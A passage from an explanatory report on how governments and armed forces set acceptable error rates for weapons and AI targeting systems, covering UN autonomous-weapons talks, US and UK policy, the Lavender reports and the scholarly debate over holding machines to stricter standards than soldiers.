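The group avoided the problem by dropping the terms from its final report, which it adopted by consensus overnight on 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were all removed, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript, the report still requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". This is a weaker requirement, because a commander may understand that a weapon often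 errs.

The text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but states interpret those words differently. Türkiye declared that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States also sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, which describes the text as non-binding.

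At the CCW's review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee.

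As reported, neither the September text nor the November mandate sets a required level of reliability or a test for measuring it. Until states agree on a standard, each government has to work out how the general rules apply to the error rates of its own weapons.

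## How do armed forces decide what error rate is acceptable?

Armed forces have set exact limits on some weapon failures, such as mines that stay live too long. No government appears to have published a limit on how often its forces may attack the wrong target. Commanders control that risk mainly through rules of engagement, estimates of civilian casualties and the rank of the officer who must approve a strike.

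### Failures with a numerical limit

| Weapon and rule | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mines, amended UN landmine protocol (1996) | Mine has not destroyed itself after 30 days | 10% |
| The same mines | Mine still works after 120 days | 0.1% |
| Cluster submunitions, US policy (2008) | Submunition does not explode | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons, US standard (1968) | Accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions | One in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
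| The same weapons | Accidental nuclear detonation in a fire, crash or similar accident | One in a million per accident |

Under the two mine limits, if an aircraft scatters 1,000 mines, up to 100 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must then disable at least 99 of those 100.

The 1% limit for submunitions, the bomblets a cluster weapon releases, still allows many duds. An American launcher could fire 12 rockets with 644 submunitions each, which at 1% would leave about 77 unexploded on the ground. The 2008 policy gave US forces until the end of 2018 to stop using weapons that exceeded the limit. In November 2017, the Pentagon let commanders keep using older stocks until it had enough better weapons to replace them. New purchases had to meet the 1% limit or have other features that made duds less dangerous. The Pentagon made this change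 because it decided that running short of cluster weapons in a major war would be worse than leaving more duds, not because it had found duds less harmful than it had thought.

No one can test a nuclear weapon a billion times, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual safety devices. If three devices each fail independently once in 1,000 cases, all three fail together once in a billion. The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. After a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps. An engineer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

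Submunition failure rates are much easier to measure, because testers know how many submunitions they fired and can find the duds on the ground. If all 300 submunitions in a test explode, testers can be about 95% confident that the dud rate in those conditions is below 1%. The rate can differ in other conditions. The US Congressional Research Service has reported that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance teams often report 10% to 30%.

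Misidentification is harder to count because forces often can't confirm who or what they hit, and because the share of attacks that hit civilians depends on who is present. Enemies also adapt to avoid being identified, unlike the soft ground that can make a fuse fail. A government could still fix the test conditions and require, for example, that a classifier flag no more than 0.1% of the civilian vehicles in a set of images as military targets. That limit would be useful, but it would not guarantee the same error rate in other conditions.

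The landmine protocol shows that a numerical limit may address only one aspect of an error. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and the protocol's technical limits restrict only how long it can make that error.

### Limits without an error rate

Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force, usually state the required confidence in words such as "reasonable certainty". For collateral damage, planners use numbers. They estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and strikes with higher estimates need approval from someone more senior. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

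A figure of this kind determines who makes the decision but does not itself forbid anything. It can also tempt staff to adjust the estimate, as the targeting staff did before the Hawija strike.

Collateral damage estimates normally leave out the chance that the target is wrong. Suppose planners expect a militant to be alone in a house and estimate no civilian deaths, but there is a 10% chance that they have the wrong house and the strike would kill a family of five. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5. Over 100 such strikes, the estimates would total zero, while the expected number of civilian deaths would be 50.

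Armed forces can limit risk without measuring it by requiring a senior officer's approval. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says that a four-star general had to approve every bomb at first. He blames the restrictions for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can count those deaths, or the civilians whom the same restrictions saved.

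Deptula also recalls planners telling him in 2015 that some targets in Syria required "100 percent certainty of zero collateral damage", and that approval could take more than 45 days. Intelligence is never completely certain, so a force that followed this rule literally would never strike those targets. In practice, each approving officer has to decide how much doubt to ignore.

Software settings can act as error limits without anyone describing them that way. Palantir has built a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that users choose the radius, the number of checks and most of the data sources, although the tool always includes a global list of protected sites. That list may be out of date. If a user sets the radius at 200 metres, the tool will not report a school 250 metres away. These settings partly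 determine how often the tool misses civilians, so a commander should approve them as carefully as a decision threshold.

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes making the commander's tolerance for risk an explicit setting. The proposed controller combines this setting with the AI's confidence at each step. When confidence is high and the commander accepts more risk, a detection can move to the next step without an analyst inspecting it. When confidence is low, the process stops until a person has checked the result. A person always makes the final decision to attack.

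The proposal is meant for a large war, in which AI might find thousands of possible targets, more than analysts could inspect in time. Assigning limited staff to the doubtful cases makes sense if the confidence scores are calibrated. But the worst detections by the US Air Force program that was "confidently wrong" would have skipped inspection under this scheme. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers fail on unfamiliar images and recommend spot checks of the raw data, mainly to find missed targets. Analysts would also need to spot-check the high-confidence detections.

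### How tolerance varies with the task

Armed forces accept many more false alarms in some tasks than in others, depending mostly on what action follows an alarm and how much time there is to check it.

| | Missile defence | Nuclear warning | Planned strike on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false alarm can cause | A wasted interceptor or the loss of a friendly aircraft | Nuclear war | The death of an innocent person and others nearby |
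| A miss can cause | Deaths on the defended ship or base | The loss of forces and leaders before they can respond | Further attacks by someone who remains at large |
| Time to check | Seconds or minutes | Minutes | Often hours or days |

A ship's crew in an empty sea can reasonably fire at anything that looks like an incoming missile. If failing to fire at a real missile is 50 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the threshold rule justifies firing once the probability that the object is a missile reaches about 2%. The same threshold would be reckless near an airport. A setting chosen for an empty sky was also unsuitable for the Patriot batteries in 2003, because they were operating among many friendly aircraft.

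Nuclear warning systems can tolerate very frequent false alarms at the first stage because an alarm only starts an assessment. After several failures of the American system, two US senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, reviewed it in 1980. They found that in 18 months it had produced about 3,700 routine alarms, roughly 150 that officers had to evaluate as a possible attack, and four that led to a higher state of alert. All of them were false. The system was still worth having because each stage ruled out most of the remaining alarms before anyone considered launching a weapon.

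Armed forces tolerate almost no error at the last stage, but there is no public figure for how much. The United States has set a limit of one in a million for the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. It has published no equivalent limit for the chance that a president launches weapons because of a false warning, although such a launch would be far more destructive. Nobody can test a president's judgement in a crisis the way engineers test switches.

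A planned strike on a person usually allows the most time to decide. Forces can often keep watching, and letting someone go may be a mistake they can correct later. This supports a demanding standard such as President Obama's "near certainty". But the highest publicly reported tolerance for misidentification comes from planned strikes, in Israel's use of Lavender.

### What policies on AI require

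The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate.

The directive's definitions require developers to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, but only down to "acceptable levels" at which the weapon can still do its job. The directive specifically states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. It does not define "acceptable", and an official summary from the Department of War similarly calls for "appropriate" reliability under realistic conditions.

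The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work that includes setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. No such thresholds appear to be public. They may exist in classified documents or in the requirements for individual weapons, where a separate threshold for each weapon would make more sense than one for all of them.

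Some of the directive's procedures are stricter than its wording on error. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before use. Tests must include an adaptive enemy. The definition of failure covers decoys and spoofing as well as software faults, so a developer cannot dismiss a successful deception as the enemy's doing. If the countermeasures expected from an enemy change substantially, the weapon may need a new review.

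The senior review requirement has large exceptions. The deputy secretary can waive it in "cases of urgent military need". Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles are exempt. The directive does not cover mines or software that is not part of a weapon system. A decision support system can therefore recommend 1,000 targets to human planners without the senior review that an autonomous weapon would need to attack one.

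The central term, "unintended engagement", fits some errors poorly. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. At Minab, the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had selected, but the planners did not know it was a school and did not intend to attack one. The definition could cover that error, but reviewers assessing how the weapon performed could record the strike as a success.

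In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No update appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", again without a number. It also ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. These could make results from different systems comparable, but someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

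Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024 on "dependable" AI. It applies to military AI in general, so it covers decision support, which the American directive does not. It repeats an earlier British principle that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Each defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. JSP 936 sets no general error rate. The word "demonstrably" means that a project team must at least produce evidence, but the team and its approvers still have to decide how reliable the system must be for its intended use.

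### Delay as a risk

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy based on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy gives no error rate and does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Alignment differs from accuracy, although a badly aligned system may also make more errors.

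Hegseth's claim may be right for some systems and wrong for others. Suppose a month of testing would reveal a fault that causes 20 wrong target recommendations a month, and that users would take six months to notice it without the test. Skipping the test would give the force the software a month earlier but lead to 120 wrong recommendations. A similar fault might hardly matter in software that drafts staff memos. For a base under daily drone attack, going without a protective device for a month could lead to more deaths than a fault in the device would.

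The strategy does not make these distinctions. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The Department of War must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. A model that gives many quick, wrong answers could do well on speed and usage, and mission impact would reveal the errors only if somebody checked the answers.

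Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing capacity to match. In May it went from allowing one company's models on its most secret networks to allowing models from eight. Generative models also change often and do many tasks, so a single test before deployment soon loses its value.

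They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented facts in answer to about 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are weak evidence about current military systems, because newer models may do better and answering trivia is different from summarising a file the model has in front of it. But the range supports their point that reliability varies greatly, which makes it more important to test a model on the job it will do.

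Hegseth's September 2026 directive on counter-drone weapons makes a better case for speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant temporary approval while they complete the paperwork. The Pentagon issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

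Temporary approval with some test evidence is sensible when drones are already attacking. But the directive may push officials to approve requests even when the evidence is poor, because an official who refuses one has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for approvals. An equal burden would require officials to record the error rate they expected in either case.

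Targeting doctrine has also moved towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but contains no such guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

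### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also requires AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement contributed to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose terms prohibited some uses of Claude, including its use in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's position on those weapons rested largely on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February 2026 statement that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

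Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should judge reliability. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the conditions in which it would use the model and is responsible for the result. Neither published an error rate for Claude in a weapon. Amodei's claim is plausible because there is little public evidence that language models can identify targets reliably, but outsiders cannot check it. A promise to use AI lawfully does not determine how reliable the model must be, because the law sets no required error rate.

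Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would also not have reduced most of the current risk. US forces used Claude for decision support in the war with Iran, with people approving the targets, and neither the ban nor the Pentagon's directive was designed for that use.

### Lavender and the 10% error rate

The best-known report of a force accepting a specific error rate for AI targeting is Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's account of the Lavender system, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender scored people there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

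About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

According to the sources, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers or relatives of militants because their communications looked similar to those of militants. It also marked people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that the target was a man would catch few of these errors. If 95 of every 100 wrongly marked people were men, the check would remove only five.

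The sample was large enough to be useful. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate for that list was probably between about 7% and 14%. The greater problem is that the result applied only to the list they had sampled. The sources said the number of marked people changed depending on where commanders set the threshold. If an initial list of 15,000 names was 90% correct and a lower threshold added 22,000 names that were 70% correct, about 8,100 of the 37,000 people, or 22%, would be wrongly marked.

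Averages also hide the weakest cases. A list that is 90% correct may include some people who are almost certainly militants and others who are no more likely than not to be militants. A commander who requires 90% confidence should apply that standard to each person, not to the list as a whole.

The ground truth is uncertain too, because the staff apparently judged the names from intelligence that could be wrong. They also checked for affiliation with an armed group, which does not always make someone a lawful target.

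The reported 10% error rate covers only a small part of the harm to civilians. The sources said that, early in the war, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, and that the army often attacked people in their homes. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked man and five civilians with him, and 10 of the marked men are civilians listed by mistake. The strikes kill 510 civilians, but the error rate includes only those 10 men. A perfect list would prevent at most 60 of the deaths, by avoiding the 10 wrong strikes.

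The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. A database that ranks people could fit both descriptions, so the important disagreement is about how officers used it. The military did not publish an error rate of its own.

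Later reporting has supported parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which a senior officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that found new suspects by their similarity to known Hamas members. He said the army had used it in 2021, with people making the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to accept that Israel had no such system, but it does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

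Other evidence also indicates that Israel raised its limits on civilian deaths. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, cited a Washington Post investigation that reported the limit had risen from one civilian to 15 for each senior Hamas member. Abraham's sources gave similar numbers for junior members and much higher ones for senior commanders, so the exact limits remain uncertain.

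In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. This suggests that about 17% of the dead were named fighters, though that share excludes any fighters Israel had not identified, and the military disputed the figures. These figures cannot establish Lavender's error rate because they combine deaths from every kind of attack and do not show which strikes began with Lavender. No public figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm or replace the 10% figure.

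## Should machines be held to a stricter standard than people?

A government that wants to limit how often its forces attack the wrong target must decide whether the same limit should apply to people and machines. Many people would demand more of machines, and some of their reasons are good, but only a few of these reasons support requiring a lower error rate. Several others support requiring better evidence or banning the machines completely.

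### What the public accepts

Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite opinion polls, partly because the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions refer to the "dictates of public conscience". In a cross-national Ipsos survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents opposed these weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) points out that such polls often give no context, so some respondents may be objecting to military force in general.

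In June 2022, researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone with a remote human pilot or one whose software chose the target. Participants said which drone they preferred. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups and varied what each group learned about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

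| What participants learned about the risk | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk was equal | About 13% |
| The risk was modestly higher with the human pilot | About 61% |
| The risk was much higher with the human pilot | About 66% |

The researchers report the 7% directly, and the other shares can be calculated from their odds ratios. They told the fifth group that the risk was equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference.

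When the risks were equal, most participants chose the human pilot. Even a slight preference for a pilot would produce this result, so it does not show that they would accept many extra deaths to keep one. Most chose the autonomous drone when it was modestly more accurate. But about a third still preferred the pilot when the drone was much less likely to hit civilians, so accuracy is not the main issue for everyone.

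Much of the initial reluctance seems to come from doubts about accuracy. A separate group of 300 Americans, who received no information about risk, put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Participants in the main experiment instead received figures they had no reason to doubt. Real voters lack such figures and would have to rely on claims from the armed forces or the manufacturer.

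American experiments have often used terrorist targets, which may have made respondents more willing to approve. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

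*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that system, but their objection had almost no association with support for the six uses overall.

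The survey questions did not include error rates, so the results cannot show whether better accuracy would change anyone's mind. They suggest that public pressure for strict standards will focus on autonomous weapons, and that decision support systems such as Maven may attract much less.

### When is algorithm aversion a mistake?

The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 article. In their experiments, participants chose whether a payment would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

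In those experiments, avoiding the model was a mistake because it was more accurate and choosing it paid better. In war, the same reaction can be more reasonable. A soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier may have been tired and may well recognise the next one. Software that makes this error will probably repeat it with every similar ambulance until somebody retrains it, so one visible error can be evidence about many future decisions.

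A force still has to weigh that evidence against the software's whole record. If the software is wrong about ambulances but makes far fewer errors overall than the soldiers it would replace, a force that abandons it will kill more people by mistake. It would be better to stop using it only where ambulances are likely to appear.

### The argument for parity

Supporters of parity would let a machine do a task once it performs at least as well as people. They start from the premise that harm to innocent people matters most when a force chooses between two ways of fighting. A family that loses a child to a mistaken strike suffers the same loss whether a pilot or a program selected the target.

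The next premise is that people err often and that training cannot prevent enough of their errors. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, lists anchoring on a first impression, overconfidence, stereotyping, stress and lack of sleep among the causes of these errors. The Kabul strike is a good example of anchoring, although we cannot tell from one case how often people err.

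Supporters also have to show that a machine can make fewer errors, at least in some situations. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case in a 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it cannot identify who is in front of it. It can also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow, and it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin was describing what robots might eventually do, and did not claim that they could do it in 2010.

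If all this is true, more innocent people would die if the better machine were banned, and anyone who supports the ban needs a reason strong enough to justify those deaths.

Heller restated his version in 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to critics. He would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can comply with the law of war "at least as well as human soldiers" and the state that wants to use it proves this. He expects that machines may soon pass this test in some fighting at sea and in the air, but that in dense towns they may need decades or may never pass. In 2022, he and the legal scholar Lena Trabucco had proposed comparing what people and machines can do now in specific situations, then forecasting how each will improve.

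The argument also assumes that the force would make about the same number of attacks whether people or machines made the decisions. A lower error rate can still mean more wrongful attacks if the total number of attacks grows, as it can when target lists are prepared faster.

### A baseline that nobody has measured

Heller's article prompted a symposium in the Harvard National Security Journal. Marta Bo, in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objected that comparing machines with people requires a benchmark for human decisions, and that none exists. She added that it is hard to settle whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or only at 70%.

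Heller accepts that psychologists cannot reproduce combat, but thinks their experiments still indicate how likely soldiers are to err. He also points to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, which are relevant because a soldier who misses a fighter may hit a bystander. But these statistics measure whether bullets went where soldiers aimed, not how often soldiers aimed at the wrong person.

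Heller's rule requires a state to prove that its machine complies at least as well as its soldiers. A state cannot prove this without measuring how often its soldiers err, and that baseline is missing. His test would therefore currently forbid many of the uses that his argument might seem to encourage. A state could change this by testing its soldiers and its machine on the same cases.

Bo also doubts that tests predict how a system will perform in new circumstances. Heller replies that nobody can train soldiers for every situation either. Exercises cannot reproduce a soldier's fear of death, whereas a machine has no such fear and can practise without eating or sleeping. This is a good argument about the amount of training but a less convincing one about its quality, since a million simulated encounters will not prepare a system for local ambulances or the enemy's latest decoy if the simulation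 leaves them out.

Bo's other main objection is that the comparison treats people and machines as alternatives when they usually work together. People label the training data and decide which behavior counts as suspicious, such as frequently changing phone numbers. The software's output then influences which people an officer considers attacking. If the officer approves a wrongful strike, the error belongs partly to the people who built the system, partly to the software and partly to the officer.

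Heller replies that some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He treats the effect of decision-support software as an open empirical question. If the software helps officers identify targets more accurately, he sees no reason to object to its influence on them. He concludes that people should stay in the loop only when the machine cannot be trusted.

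Trust is a matter of degree, and a reviewer may catch some of the software's errors while adding others, so that conclusion is too simple. As Bo's objection implies, testers can find out which effect is larger only by testing the officer and the software together.

### Can a machine exercise judgement?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic reject more of Heller's approach. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they argue that he analyses war as an engineering problem and then faults people for falling short of a machine's standards. They think the law of war was written for flawed human beings who understand what it means to kill someone, and that a program's output, however accurate, is no substitute for that understanding.

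Heller answers that much of the law requires less understanding than his critics suppose. It places people and objects in one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, or fighting or surrendering, generally by what is visible. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. Someone who wants to surrender has to show it, such as by raising his hands. Heller adds that people are bad at reading one another's minds, so they would constantly break a law that required it.

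His point is persuasive for tanks, warships and soldiers in uniform. It is weaker for the many cases where status depends on what somebody is doing or how people use a building. Heller gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns as a case that needs human judgement. Fighters without uniforms and buildings with both military and civilian uses are common in recent wars and create similar difficulties. The dispute therefore supports different rules for different targets more than it supports either side's general position.

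Schwarz and Renic also criticise Heller's evidence for machine accuracy. The 94.78% score he cited for object recognition came from a technology company's own material, and the claim of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure measures how a weapon would perform on a battlefield. In his reply, Heller agrees that states should be sceptical of corporate claims, but says his argument requires only that machines may eventually do better in some situations.

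He also asks his critics whether they would change their minds if machines proved better. If they would, the disagreement is about evidence; otherwise, they are willing to accept more civilian deaths to keep humans making the decisions, and should say so. This is a fair challenge. Schwarz and Renic make some claims that tests could refute, such as their prediction that poor data will make these systems brittle. But no test could refute their claim that machines must not make decisions whose meaning they cannot grasp.

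### Who answers for a machine's error?

A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian can go to prison, but a program cannot. The people who build and use the program may also escape blame, since the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not know where the weapon would be used. Critics call this a responsibility gap.

Heller replies, in Bo's summary, that such gaps already exist. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, usually nobody has committed a crime. Autonomous weapons would therefore be a particular concern only if they made the gap larger, and they might make it smaller if they misidentified fewer targets.

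Bo thinks this accepts too much of the status quo, and the American casualty files support her. They record no disciplinary action for any of the incidents, so matching the human record would be a very low standard. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest to the machine. As automated systems took over more of the flying, pilots still tended to be held responsible for accidents.

In reply to the general worry, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases somebody decided to deploy the autonomous weapon, and that person is responsible for what follows. He is right that people make this decision, but if a developer hid poor test results from the commander, the developer deserves most of the blame. To establish this, investigators would need the test reports, the software's settings and a record of what the commander knew.

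The public seems less concerned about legal accountability than scholars are. In a survey of 1,037 Americans by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

Accountability is a good reason to require better records for machines and a named officer who approves each system for a particular use. It does not by itself justify requiring a lower error rate, because a grieving family may need someone to answer for a death however rare such deaths are. But accountability could lower the error rate indirectly, because developers and users have less reason to improve a system if nobody suffers consequences when it kills the wrong people.

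### Is it worse to die by a machine's decision?

Some opponents believe that a machine violates a person's dignity when it decides to kill them, even if it has correctly identified them as a lawful target. They argue that the machine reduces a human being to data and does not understand what death means. The victim also loses any chance that the attacker will take pity.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the victim may not care who or what made the decision, and that human soldiers often show little respect for the people they kill. Ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Heller cites "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at possible enemy hiding places without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic respond that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it.

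Heller doubts that pity makes war more humane overall, because the emotions that lead one soldier to spare an enemy come with others that lead soldiers to kill unlawfully. This is hard to check, because armies count the people they kill but rarely record those a soldier decided to spare.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but still considers it strong enough to justify a ban. No improvement in accuracy would answer this objection, so a government that accepts it does not need to set an error rate for these weapons.

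Opponents can also weigh dignity against lives. Someone who would accept up to 105 deaths by human decision rather than 100 by machine decision is in effect requiring the machine to outperform people by about 5%. This is a coherent reason for a stricter standard, but its supporters should be willing to state the margin and defend it to those who would bear the risk. A margin of 5% might be defensible, but it would be very hard to justify accepting 200 deaths by human decision rather than 100 by machine decision.

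Americans seem to give dignity some weight, but not much. A month after their main experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka questioned 836 of the participants again. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many were willing to set that concern aside if the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of drone, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

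### One fault in many weapons

A better reason to be strict is that machines are more likely to make the same mistake together. A thousand weapons with the same software may well all misidentify the same vehicle, perhaps on the same day, whereas a thousand soldiers will not, because their habits and experience differ. Machines could therefore make no more errors than people on average and still carry a much greater risk of disaster.

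People also share errors, as they did with Curveball's story and the Minab database entry. Software has an advantage, since engineers can correct a known fault in every copy at once. But they first have to notice the fault, and fast systems can make many attacks before anyone does.

For this reason, a state should demand stronger evidence before it gives one system to a whole army than before it promotes one soldier to command. It could start with a few units, compare their results and keep the ability to switch the system off everywhere. These precautions would reduce the damage from a hidden fault without requiring a lower average error rate.

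### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands?

Nathan Wood (2024) argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no single score can describe a weapon's reliability, because reliability depends on where the weapon is used and who uses it. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who regularly clears out the sand may get better results in that desert than a novice would.

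His example of an anti-radiation missile is closer to the problem of misidentification. The missile flies towards the strongest radio source it detects and generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a crew fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, the missile has worked as designed, and the crew made the error by using it there.

Wood concludes that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. They should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use conventional ones, not machines with people. He points out that an autonomous weapon needs a large human team. Replacing one rifleman with a robot might require a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and the robot's performance would depend on all of them.

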